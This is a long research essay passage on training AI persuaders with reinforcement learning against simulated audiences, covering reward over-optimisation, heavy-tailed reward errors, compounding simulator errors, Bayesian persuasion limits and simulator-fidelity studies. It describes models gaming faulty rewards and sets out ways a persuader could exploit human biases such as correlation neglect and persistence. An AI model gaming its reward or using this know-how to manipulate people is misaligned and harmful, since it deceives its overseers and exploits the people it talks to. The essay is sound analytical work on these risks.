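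A more capable persuader may not find a simulator's faults sooner. In these experiments, a model with six billion weights peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion. But the experiments compared only two sizes, and both models are very weak by current standards. Gao and colleagues thought their models could not deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

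Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for RL also fits preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model to exploit. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, cites a result showing that the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods similar to best-of-k selection.

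What Gao and colleagues could not pin down was the effect of more human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula for it. If the true effects of the original model's messages follow a normal distribution, no method of optimisation can gain more than

s × √( 2 × min[ KL, log(1 + 2pM) ] )

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and *p* is the share of possible replies that suit any one prompt. The KL part puts a limit on RL as well as on selection. With *s* = 2 pp it allows 3.5 pp at the KL of 12 drafts and 6.9 pp at the KL of 1,000, just above the perfect simulator's results in the table. An RL run that reached a KL of 50 could in principle gain 20 pp. But that figure relies on the normal distribution holding for messages so unusual that the original model would practically never write them,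 and nobody has checked whether any message that good exists.

The formula is less encouraging for a would-be persuader about data, because more comparisons raise the limit only slowly. If each of the 56,283 conversations behind Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model counts as one comparison, ten times as many would raise the limit by about 10% if *p* is 1, and by about 22% if *p* is one in a thousand. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-weight reward model standing in for people. The square root of log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true reward. Plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models, so the exact curve is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues did not train a model by RL or use human preferences. Their result covers only reward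 models that learn from comparisons, whereas a role-playing simulator learns about people from general text.

Collecting new data during training may help more than starting with a larger dataset. If a developer stops *k* times to retrain the reward model on people's reactions to the current persuader, Gao and colleagues' RL curve implies an extra gain of β × d × log *k*. They derived this under simplifying assumptions and didn't test it.

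### Rare errors with enormous scores

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for KL divergence from the original model, as Liu and colleagues did. They hope that a model that stays close to the original can't exploit the reward's faults very much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this works depends on how often extreme errors in the reward occur. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

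An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. Suppose one reply in a million triggers a fault in the simulator and scores 1,000, while ordinary replies score about zero. A persuader that gives the faulty reply 1% of the time earns an average score of about 10. Its KL is only 0.08, about a twentieth of the KL from choosing among 12 drafts, because the other 99% of its replies are the same as before. Its effect on people hardly changes either. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero and be no more useful than the original.

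Light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, are much less harmful. If they are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory that does not assume independence.

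The worst case looks unlikely for ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched directly for text that would earn an extreme score. A model that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have gained only 0.026 points of reward while moving far from the original model (a KL divergence of 13). *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that widely used open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially. In those experiments, using the Rényi divergence instead of KL to measure distance from the original model reduced the damage.

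A cap on the reward rules out the catastrophe. Liu and colleagues' simulated characters could award at most 3 points for a decision, so no single conversation could score 1,000. A cap doesn't stop a persuader from learning a trick that earns the full 3 points every time. Rewards based on raw counts of likes or shares have no such cap, and a few posts get enormous counts.

### Errors that build up during a conversation

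In a conversation, the simulator scores the persuader's messages and also generates the replies the persuader has to answer. If a simulated voter is persuaded at the second exchange, where a real voter would have objected, the persuader spends the remaining exchanges practising for a conversation that wouldn't have happened and doesn't learn to answer the objection.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, put a limit on the resulting error. Let δ be the gap between the simulator's probabilities for the next reply and real people's, added up over all possible replies. If δ is the same at each of H exchanges and each exchange can earn a reward of up to Rmax, the persuader's true total reward differs from its simulated one by at most

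Rmax × δ × H(H+1)/2

An early error counts more than a late one because it affects every exchange that follows. The multiplier is 21 for a conversation of six exchanges, the typical length in the 2026 trials, and 78 for one of twelve. These figures assume that each exchange is rewarded separately. If only the person's final view matters, as it usually does in persuasion, the same reasoning gives a limit of Rmax × δ × H, which doubles when the conversation doubles in length.

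These are worst cases, because a real conversation can recover from a misunderstanding and a simulated one can drift back to something realistic. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, calls the idea that errors compound steadily and independently a useful baseline but not an established law. The evidence it reviews suggests that runs tend to either go fine or derail badly, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen.

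Wang and colleagues also used RL with a simulated user to train a small model to edit documents and tutor in mathematics. Training with a simulator that only followed a prompt raised accuracy in mathematics from 82.3% to 89.3% but lowered the editing score from 32.2 to 26.1. With a simulator trained on more realistic conversations, the model reached 91.5% in mathematics and 34.6 in editing. A larger model played the user in those conversations, so the experiment doesn't show what calibrating the simulator to real people would achieve.

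The drop in editing is a bad sign for persuasion training, because it occurred even though the simulator supplied only the conversation. The reward in both tasks came from comparing the final result with a correct answer. In persuasion training, the simulator supplies the conversation and the reward, so a simulator that agrees too easily distorts both.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) suggests starting each simulated conversation from the opening of a real one and continuing for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. The simulator can then learn from fresh conversations with the improved model. However, a model can't learn to plan further ahead than the simulations run. A persuader trained this way might get good at answering the next objection but never learn the benefit of listening for four exchanges first.

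### Limits that come from the audience

Even a perfect simulator would not make every audience persuadable. Economists have worked out how far information alone can move someone who reasons correctly, starting with an example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty and will convict if that rises to at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of the truth and chooses what to investigate, but must by law report the result honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works.

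Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation reveals the truth, the judge convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets the most convictions with a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. This test points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge's belief in their guilt reaches exactly 50%, which is enough to convict.

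No test can raise the conviction rate above 60%. If a judge follows Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability in light of evidence, the judge's beliefs across all possible test results must average to the initial 30%. Each conviction requires a belief of at least 50%, so the conviction rate can't exceed 0.3 / 0.5. By the same calculation, someone who gives a claim a 10% chance and won't act until that chance reaches 90% will act at most about 11% of the time, however skilled the persuader.

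The averaging rule also implies that a rational audience that understands how a persuader picks its evidence can't shift towards the persuader's side on average, whatever that side is. In the 2026 trials, people moved an average of 13 points towards the statements the AI argued for. Agreement with a policy isn't a probability, and some of the facts may have been new and important to people. Still, a shift that large suggests real audiences break at least one of the model's assumptions.

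The requirement of honesty is an obvious candidate. A chatbot can leave out inconvenient facts or make up convenient ones. If the audience knows this, the persuader does worse than in the model. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) points out that a judge who knows that a prosecutor always claims guilt will ignore the claim and acquit every time. If the audience doesn't know, the persuader can do better than 60%. People in the 2026 trials were very poor at telling when their partner's claims were wrong, which favours the persuader in a single conversation. Over several conversations, the audience may learn to trust the persuader less, as the quiz takers did with Claude.

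People also tend to change their minds too little. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) considers a judge who starts out 25% sure of guilt, convicts at 50%, and moves only halfway to the belief that the evidence supports. A fully rational judge would convict up to half the time. To bring this stubborn judge to 50%, the prosecutor needs evidence strong enough to justify 75%, which is possible in only a third of cases. But the stubborn judge never completely rules out guilt, so the prosecutor can try again after a bad result. Repeated evidence raises the conviction rate above a third, though Azrieli and Das show that it can't exceed 62.5%. Stubbornness therefore makes a single message less effective but rewards persistence, which takes a chatbot almost no effort.

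The mistake that helps a persuader most is counting related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, models a persuader who wants people to be at least two-thirds sure of the wrong one of two equally likely possibilities. With one signal, this works at most a third of the time. With three coordinated signals it can work half the time, with ten two-thirds of the time, and with enough of them almost always. People judge each signal correctly on its own but don't notice that the signals are coordinated. Levy and colleagues describe this as a worst case, in which people notice no connection at all. It offers one reason why 37 claims in a single chat might be so persuasive. All 37 come from one persuader with one aim, so a listener who treats them as separate evidence will change their mind too much.

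Real persuasion differs from the model in other ways, some of which lower the limit and some of which raise it. Real people can stop listening, which the judge can't do, and this lowers the limit. The persuader in the model also can't change what the judge wants or offer anything in return. That leaves out flattery, friendship and threats, which raise the limit.

de Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, extended the calculation of the best strategy to many kinds of faulty reasoning. To use the result, a persuader has to know which fault the audience has, and *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) simply assumes that it does. Training on simulated people is one way to get that knowledge, but only if the simulator reproduces human mistakes. A simulator that reasons better than people would hide weaknesses that a persuader could use, and one with mistakes of its own would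 teach tricks that fail on people.

### Whether human persuasion is already near its ceiling

A different argument is that evolution has already brought human persuasion close to the best possible, so a machine has much less room to outdo us at it than at mathematics. For as long as people have lived in groups, those who could win allies, partners and disputes have tended to leave more descendants, while nobody's survival depended on proving theorems.

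This argument has some merit, and it applies to listeners as well. People who believed whatever they heard would have done badly, so evolution presumably made us resistant to persuasion too. But evolution produces traits that worked well enough in past conditions, and those conditions did not prepare speakers or listeners for text conversations with strangers about the details of tax policy.

If most people were near a ceiling, we would also expect the best persuaders to be only slightly better than the rest. But in the 2026 trials, elite debaters were about 1.8 times as persuasive as random crowd workers. Selection, training and preparation together explain that gap, and all three are available to a machine. Coaching brought no clear improvement to the debaters who received it, which fits the ceiling argument better, but eight hours of coaching is a short time to improve on years of competition.

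A stronger reply is that AI has an advantage in speed and volume. Evolution could improve what people say, but it couldn't enable them to produce 300 words in under a second or instantly recall facts on any subject. In the 2026 trials, the AI beat the coached debaters only when it could write faster and at greater length, so a ceiling on skill wouldn't have stopped it.

The reply that bears most directly on training is that an AI persuader can practise more. Liu and colleagues' persuader could get through more conversations in one training run than the professional canvassers had typically held in their careers. A simulation can also show how the same person would have reacted to a different opening, whereas a canvasser finds out only whether the person signed up. However, this practice is useful only to the extent that the simulator resembles real people, whom the canvassers practised on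 directly.

The ceiling argument is most convincing for in-person persuasion between people who know each other, the conditions in which human persuasion evolved. Much of what works there, such as status, tone of voice, shared history and the fear of losing a friend, doesn't appear in the text given to a simulator, so training on simulated audiences helps little.

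## How closely simulated audiences match real people

One way to check a simulated audience is to put it in a real person's place partway through a conversation and compare its next reply with what the person wrote. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used this method on 2,790 conversations in which an AI sales agent for a Chinese matchmaking service messaged parents seeking a partner for an adult child. The parents were spending their own money, and payment records show that 793 of them bought the service.

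Chen picked points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each parent's messages. At each point, the simulator (Anthropic's Claude) received the real conversation so far and facts about the family, such as income, education and the child's age, and wrote the parent's next message. A language model then sorted each message, real or simulated, into one of five stages, scored from 0 to 4: resisting, exploring, engaging, considering and deciding. The parent and the simulator were responding to the same conversation, so a difference between them can't come from the sales agent treating them differently. For parents who paid, Chen cut the conversation off at the payment so that later messages couldn't reveal the result.

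The simulator made people who didn't buy seem more interested than they were. Across 374 conversations, it placed these non-buyers 0.40 of a stage too high on average. It placed eventual buyers 0.09 of a stage too high, which could be chance. Real non-buyers were resisting in 25.1% of the sampled messages and considering in 21.9%, while simulated non-buyers were resisting in 13.5% and considering in 40.1%. In one case, the real parent wrote "busy" where the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. The share of non-buyers who seemed about to buy was the same for real and simulated people, at 4.3%.

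Simulated buyers match real ones less closely than their average stage suggests. They were considering in 46.6% of messages, compared with 33.7% for real buyers, and the average was about right only because other differences offset this gap. The simulator produced too much deliberation among buyers, and the excess was somewhat larger among people who went on to leave.

The reaction to each tactic matters more for training than the overall average, because a persuader learns which tactics earn a reward. After a sales pitch, 45% of real parents were considering the purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%, which is no real difference. When the agent pushed to close the sale, 18.9% of real parents resisted, but only 10.7% of simulated ones did.

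Chen concludes that this simulator rewards pressure that real customers ignore or punish. The figures show only that it exaggerates the benefit of pitching. Real parents were considering far more often after a pitch than after a neutral question, though the agent may have pitched mainly to parents who already seemed interested. The difference was about 42 points for real parents and 70 for simulated ones. A persuader trained with a reward like Liu and colleagues', which is given for each increase in apparent openness, would learn to pitch too often.

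### Telling the simulator it may lose interest

Chen tried the obvious fix of telling the simulator that real customers are sometimes bored, curt or impatient, and also replaced Claude with a model from a different family. The table shows how many stages too high each simulator placed its customers. The last column combines non-buyers and buyers in the service's actual proportions, 72% and 28%.

| Simulator | Conversations | Non-buyers | Buyers | At the actual mix |
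|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 374 | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 200 | +0.43 | +0.10 | +0.33 |
| Claude, told it may lose interest | 200 | +0.10 | −0.19 | +0.02 |

The instruction made the simulator less keen as both buyer and non-buyer. That nearly corrected the non-buyers but made the buyers too reluctant, so the gap between the two groups hardly changed (0.30 of a stage before, 0.29 after). Chen argues that developers train language models to be helpful and responsive, with very few examples of how people drift away, so a model can act uninterested when told to but can't predict who is about to leave. Chen concludes that prompting can't solve this, and that a simulator would have to learn from real conversations that people abandoned or use a separate model of willingness to control how cooperative it is.

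That conclusion is harder to draw than it looks, because Chen sorted the parents by what they did later, and no simulator could have had that information.

If half of a group of parents with identical histories wrote "busy" and left, and the other half asked the price and paid, a perfect simulator would give each reply half the time. Its simulated parents would still seem too keen when compared with the real parents who left, and too reluctant when compared with those who paid.

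The instructed simulator shows this pattern, and its average error at the actual mix is close to zero. It may be about as good as the conversation history allows, or it may be failing to use clues that a person would notice. Chen's comparison can't show which. The uninstructed simulator is clearly flawed, since a lack of foresight can't explain its average error of 0.31.

This objection doesn't apply to the finding about pitches, which doesn't depend on sorting parents by outcome. But Chen reports that finding only for the uninstructed simulator, and a developer would most want to know whether a better prompt would correct the problem. The data also come from one service in one culture, where parents often refuse indirectly, and a language model assigned all the stages. A labelling model from another family produced a slightly larger gap between buyers and non-buyers, so the gap is unlikely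 to be due to a quirk of the labeller.

### Comparisons with people playing a part

Other comparisons cover more simulators and more kinds of people, but their participants were acting out a task. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent has to change a booking or handle an order. They gave 451 people tasks such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and had 31 simulators attempt the same 165 tasks with the same agent.

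The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers made the tasks easier by volunteering details that people left out. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's messages. People were more likely to complain, whereas simulators tended to redirect the conversation politely.

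The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of resemblance to people that runs from 0 to 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best of four models trained specifically to imitate users or act more like humans scored 67.2. Zhou and colleagues also rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the faults they had found. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This shows that a good prompt is hard to write, but the test covered only 50 tasks and doesn't rule one out.

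Simulated customers also rated the service inaccurately. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more humanlike than people did and overstated how willing people would be to use it again. Such errors can distort training when the reward comes from the simulator's own reports, as it often does in persuasion training.

Switching simulators can change an agent's score as much as a real improvement in the agent would. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the same agent succeeded on 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent always failed with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed.

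By design, the agent's success rate across these levels averaged 50% with the simulator. With American participants it averaged 45.2%. The averages were close because errors at different levels partly cancelled, but at a typical level the two rates differed by about 15 points. Tasks that the agent had failed all five times with the simulator succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Some of that is a selection effect, because some of these tasks will have failed all five times by chance. Even so, the cancellation shows that an accurate average can hide large errors about particular cases.

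The errors were also larger for some groups than others, with a typical gap of 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A persuader trained on a simulator like this might learn methods that work much better on some groups than others, and you couldn't tell from its training scores.

An audience model also has to react sensibly to a persuader unlike any it has seen, because RL keeps changing the persuader. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *ConvApparel*. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. They secretly sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to an assistant made deliberately confusing and unhelpful. People who got the bad assistant reported more frustration and less satisfaction.

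The researchers compared three ways of building a simulator. The first prompted a model to quit if it became too annoyed. The second also retrieved three similar human conversations at each turn as examples, and the third trained the model directly on the human conversations. Meshi and Goldman (2026) report in Google's summary of the results, also called *ConvApparel*, that the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally patient with the bad assistant. The two simulators built from human data became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, although they had learned only from conversations with the good assistant. A trained classifier still identified nearly all the simulated conversations as artificial.

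This is encouraging for anyone building a better simulated audience, because the simulators had learned something about people that carried over to a new situation. But the bad assistant was bad in fairly ordinary ways, and a persuader trained for thousands of updates might behave in ways much further from the original data.

None of these three studies can measure whether an agent changes what someone wants. A person told to return an item can't decide to keep it, and Chen points out that τ-bench's standard simulated customer ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal. The clothes shoppers had more freedom because they chose as if for themselves, but they weren't spending their own money. A simulator could copy these people's wording, patience and complaints perfectly and still be far too easy to persuade.

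### Predicting which messages will persuade

Survey experiments measure changes in attitude directly, and language models forecast their results well. For the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. They asked GPT-4 to answer as participants would after seeing each experiment's material, then compared the simulated groups' answers to predict the effects. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, at least as high as that of human forecasters.

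The study later appeared in Nature. Bickley, an economist writing about that version, notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, and that combining its forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. The exaggeration wouldn't matter much for training, because a simulator that doubled every effect would still rank the best message first.

Training requires a simulated audience that can rank different messages on the same issue, and a correlation across many experiments is little evidence of that ability. Suppose the average effect varies between issues with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and messages on a single issue vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2 points. A forecaster who knows each issue's average exactly, but can't tell which message on it is best, would achieve a correlation of 3/√13, or 0.83. This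 example uses invented numbers and isn't evidence that GPT-4 made its predictions this way, but it shows that a correlation like 0.85 is possible without any ability to choose between messages on the same issue.

Megastudies are a better test because they compare many interventions on the same outcome. When the researchers had GPT-4 predict the results of 15 megastudies, its correlations with the real results were lower than for the survey experiments but comparable to those of experts. They also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most harmful ones from an existing set. Best-of-k selection only requires the model to choose among existing messages.

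Tailoring a message is harder still, because it depends on knowing what works for whom. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when an argument would persuade parents but not other people. Imitating particular individuals is also difficult. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which "digital twins" failed to reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on.

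In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) tested simulated replies to real persuasion attempts from r/ChangeMyView, where the person who posted an opinion marks any reply that changed their mind. The researchers deleted that person's final message and had a simulator write a replacement, using a profile built from the person's Reddit activity. A judge model then read the conversation with the simulated ending and scored how persuaded the person seemed.

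In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful conversation, the successful one got the higher score 66.9% of the time, compared with 60.5% when the simulator didn't have the profile and 50% by chance. When the judge scored the real final messages instead, the figure was 96%. The judge was therefore good at identifying changes of mind, and most of the error came from the simulator's predictions of how the person would respond.

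If scores are normally distributed and successes are as common as failures, 66.9% is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3. The earlier illustration of best-of-k selection used the same value, and choosing from 12 drafts gained about 1 percentage point. The correlation may be lower when training a persuader. The Reddit conversations differed in topic, person and persuader, and any of those differences could help a simulator guess the result. Those clues are missing in training, where the simulator has to distinguish between several messages to the same person.

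Han and colleagues also had five people hold 50 conversations with an AI persuader, then repeated the conversations with simulators based on the people's descriptions of themselves. The judge's scores for the human and simulated versions correlated at 0.45 to 0.50, which the researchers take as support for using simulated audiences. With only 50 conversations, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.65. The scores also came from a model rating the conversations, so they don't measure what the five people believed afterwards.

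### Building better simulators

Training on more human data can make a simulator more accurate. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained language models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. This brought the best model's predictions 36% closer to the real distribution of responses in studies that were not in its training data. The result suggests that training on some experiments helps a model predict responses in others, though a survey response is much simpler than a conversation.

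A persuader may also need to train on an audience that learns. In *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (2025), Shapira, Madmon and colleagues collected 87,000 decisions from 245 people playing a game against automated travel agents. In each round, the travel agent saw seven reviews of a hotel with their scores and sent the player the text of one, and the player chose whether to go. Players earned a point for choosing a good hotel or avoiding a bad one, and they found out after each round whether they had been right.

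The 12 travel agents followed different strategies. One always sent the best review, and another sent the best review for good hotels and the worst for bad ones. Each player met six of the 12, and the researchers tried to predict how people would respond to the six agents that were missing from the training data. RL creates a similar problem for an audience model, because the persuader can learn strategies that the model's training data doesn't cover.

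Shapira and colleagues added simulated players to the human data. These players followed simple rules based on past rounds and the content of the review, and became more likely to make the right choice as the game went on. Training on both kinds of data raised accuracy by 7.1% on the hardest 15% of cases. Gradual learning was an important part of the simulation, which fits the quiz experiment in which people trusted Claude less after catching it arguing for wrong answers. But the hotel players got clear feedback every round, while someone who hears an argument about tax policy may never find out whether it was sound.

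The travel agents could also choose only from existing reviews, so the game is a good test of how people respond to selective evidence, but not of how they would respond to a persuader that can write anything.

Another approach is to build known human errors into the simulator. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave language models explicit formulas for changing their beliefs. One of these, Grether's model, adjusts Bayes' rule with two exponents. When there are two possibilities, such as guilt and innocence, it can be written as

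new odds = (strength of evidence)^β × (old odds)^α

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. Setting both exponents to 1 gives Bayes' rule. A β below 1 means someone reacts too little to evidence, and an α below 1 means they give too little weight to their earlier beliefs.

Suppose a judge is 30% sure of guilt and then hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Under Bayes' rule, the judge becomes 63% sure. The judge would reach only 46% with β at 0.5, and 77% with β at 1.5. If 50% is enough to convict, only the underreacting judge, with β at 0.5, acquits.

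Cheng and colleagues tested this with trial records from 1674 to 1913 from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. When a prompt described a formula, large models generally shifted their beliefs in the direction it predicts, but small models did so inconsistently. The researchers therefore used RL to train three small models, giving a higher reward the closer a model's stated belief came to the formula's answer. This reduced average error by 26.5% for settings outside the range used in training.

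Following a formula accurately is useful only if the formula describes people, so the researchers fitted Grether's two exponents to the verdicts from each of 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases. Stronger models given the fitted values matched the real verdicts more often than models told to play a persona, by roughly 4.7% to 9.1%. Fitting the exponents to past verdicts presumably helped. The researchers treat the verdicts as a judge's, but juries usually decided cases at the Old Bailey, so each pair of exponents blends many people's reasoning.

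The researchers also trained small models to act as prosecutors and shift a simulated court's belief. They trained some only on courts that followed Bayes' rule, and others on a mixture of courts with different biases. Those trained on the mixture changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more, even when the audience was GPT-5-mini. Example transcripts suggest that they had learned to stress causal links, anticipate counterarguments and take more care with weak evidence.

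Varying the audience is sensible because a persuader trained on only one kind of listener may learn tactics that fail on others. But these gains are modest, and Cheng and colleagues measured them only on language models. Real people might combine several biases or switch between them, and de Clippel and Zhang's theory implies that the best strategy depends on which bias the persuader faces.

### Why accurate predictions can still mislead

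A simulator can predict most people's responses correctly and still rank the wrong message highest. Chen cites *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), whose statistical framework shows that a model with 90% accuracy can bias an estimate by about 30% if its errors are correlated.

Suppose message A persuades 50 people out of 100 and message B persuades 45. A simulator predicts 90 of the 100 responses correctly for each message. For A, five of the ten mistakes turn a refusal into an acceptance and five do the reverse, so A still scores 50. But B is a hard sales pitch, and all ten mistakes turn a refusal into an acceptance, so B scores 55. Training would then favour the less persuasive message. The matchmaking simulator produces too much deliberation after pitches, which is the kind of one-sided error that could cause this. Simulating more people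 wouldn't help, because one-sided mistakes don't cancel out.

Real people's responses can reveal such errors. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* finds simulated participants unreliable as replacements for people and focuses mainly on using model predictions alongside human data. In the example above, showing message B to a sample of real people would reveal that the simulator scores it ten points too high, and the developer could subtract those ten points. For AI agents in general, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

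Checking a simulated audience's judgments of persuasiveness against real people takes many participants, because the differences between messages are small compared with the differences between people. If shifts in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two messages takes about 3,100 people. A developer could instead spread those people across many pairs of messages, which would test how well the simulator ranks messages in general but wouldn't reliably show which message in a given pair is more persuasive. The result would apply to the messages the persuader writes now, so the developer would have to repeat the test after enough further training.

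## Persuaders trained and tested on simulated people

Despite these flaws, several research groups have trained persuaders on simulated people and then tested them on more simulated people, with no human audience at any stage. Such experiments can show how fast a persuader learns to win over a particular audience and whether its skill carries over to another audience played by a language model, but not whether it carries over to humans.

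The experiment by Liu and colleagues is the most detailed, with a training loop that rewards both a change in belief and a final decision. In one test scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to convince the head of critical care to give up a method of detecting sepsis that he helped to pioneer. The simulated head of critical care has instructions, which the persuader never sees, to attack the statistics behind the new method and to become more stubborn at any hint of an administrative motive. He also fears that a change would reopen a review of two complications linked to his method. The officer's strongest argument, that the hospital could lose its status as a top-level trauma centre, is also the one most likely to harden his resistance.

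The character follows a checklist before each decision. If the persuader's last two messages added nothing new, the conversation ends. If there is no concrete request yet, the character makes no decision. The character refuses a request that violates its values and fully accepts one that resolves every concern.

The table shows how conversations ended in 120 test scenarios, all with Qwen3-14B playing the character. Every persuader had the same instructions and could write at most three sentences per message.

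| Persuader | Full acceptance (%) | Conditional acceptance (%) | No decision (%) | Refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.0 | 25.0 | 65.8 | 4.2 |
| Trained on belief changes only | 19.2 | 37.5 | 35.8 | 7.5 |
| Trained on final decisions only | 24.2 | 18.3 | 49.2 | 8.3 |
| Trained on decisions and the judge's score | 35.8 | 20.8 | 39.2 | 4.2 |
| Trained on all three | 52.5 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 9.2 |
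| GPT-5.6 Luna, instructions only | 25.0 | 35.8 | 33.3 | 5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instructions only | 25.8 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 6.7 |

Most of the improvement came from getting characters to decide. They rarely refused the untrained model, but two-thirds of its conversations ended without a decision. Full training cut that share to 17.5%, while refusals rose and conversations shortened from an average of 8.1 exchanges to 5.7. Part of the jump from 5.0% to 52.5% therefore came from learning to ask for a decision, which is a basic sales skill. But the trained persuader also won full acceptance in 26 of the 62 scenarios where none of the five models working from instructions alone had.

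The lead over outcome-based training (52.5% against 35.8%) is less certain. Liu and colleagues ran each version once and used the test scenarios to pick its best checkpoint. Without belief rewards, acceptance rose from 21.7% at the 60th update to 35.8% at the 80th, the last test they report. The belief rewards probably made learning faster, but the persuader trained without them might have caught up with more training.

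There is good reason to expect belief rewards to speed up learning. Without them, all four attempts at a scenario earned the same final reward in 21% of groups overall and about 35% late in training, so the persuader learned nothing from those groups. With belief rewards at their usual weight, the final rewards were identical in only 10.3% of groups, and in most of those the belief rewards still differed between attempts.

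### Why a larger reward for changing beliefs backfired

When Liu and colleagues doubled λ, the weight on belief changes, from 0.5 to 1, the best acceptance rate fell to 30.0%. The characters' beliefs still changed, with an average final score of +0.67, the same as with the most successful persuader. But only 38.5% of the conversations that ended with a belief score above 0.5 led to full acceptance, compared with 67.0% for the most successful persuader.

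The belief rewards are nearly the same for full and conditional acceptance. With λ at 0.5, their sum averaged 0.479 in conversations that ended in full acceptance and 0.461 in those that ended in conditional acceptance. A character who says "yes, if the paperwork checks out" has already changed its mind almost completely, so settling the condition adds little belief reward. The larger final reward for full acceptance makes settling it worthwhile.

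Doubling λ made that difference matter less. The training method also rescales the decision rewards within each group of four attempts but not the belief rewards, so λ has about three times the influence its value suggests. At a λ of 1, belief changes supplied about 27% of the learning signal, up from 16%.

Liu and colleagues then labelled 5,108 of the persuaders' messages by type and found that the two rewards favoured different behaviour. Spelling out who would do what, and by when, was associated with a 16.4-point higher chance of acceptance but scored lowest on the belief reward. Open questions about the character's worries scored highest on the belief reward and had no clear link to acceptance. A persuader rewarded mostly for belief changes therefore learns to make people feel understood and has less incentive to secure their acceptance. By the 80th update, the persuader with the doubled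 weight won full acceptance in 17.5% of scenarios and conditional acceptance in 43.3%.

During training, acceptance peaked at 58.3% with the doubled weight and at 52.1% with the usual one. A developer going by these scores would have chosen the doubled weight, which was the wrong setting.

Both measures came from the same simulated person, so this failure did not depend on a mismatch between the simulator and real people. The character's reported feelings poorly predicted its actions, just as people's ratings of the AI's advice poorly predicted theirs in the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues.

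### The same persuader in front of other audiences

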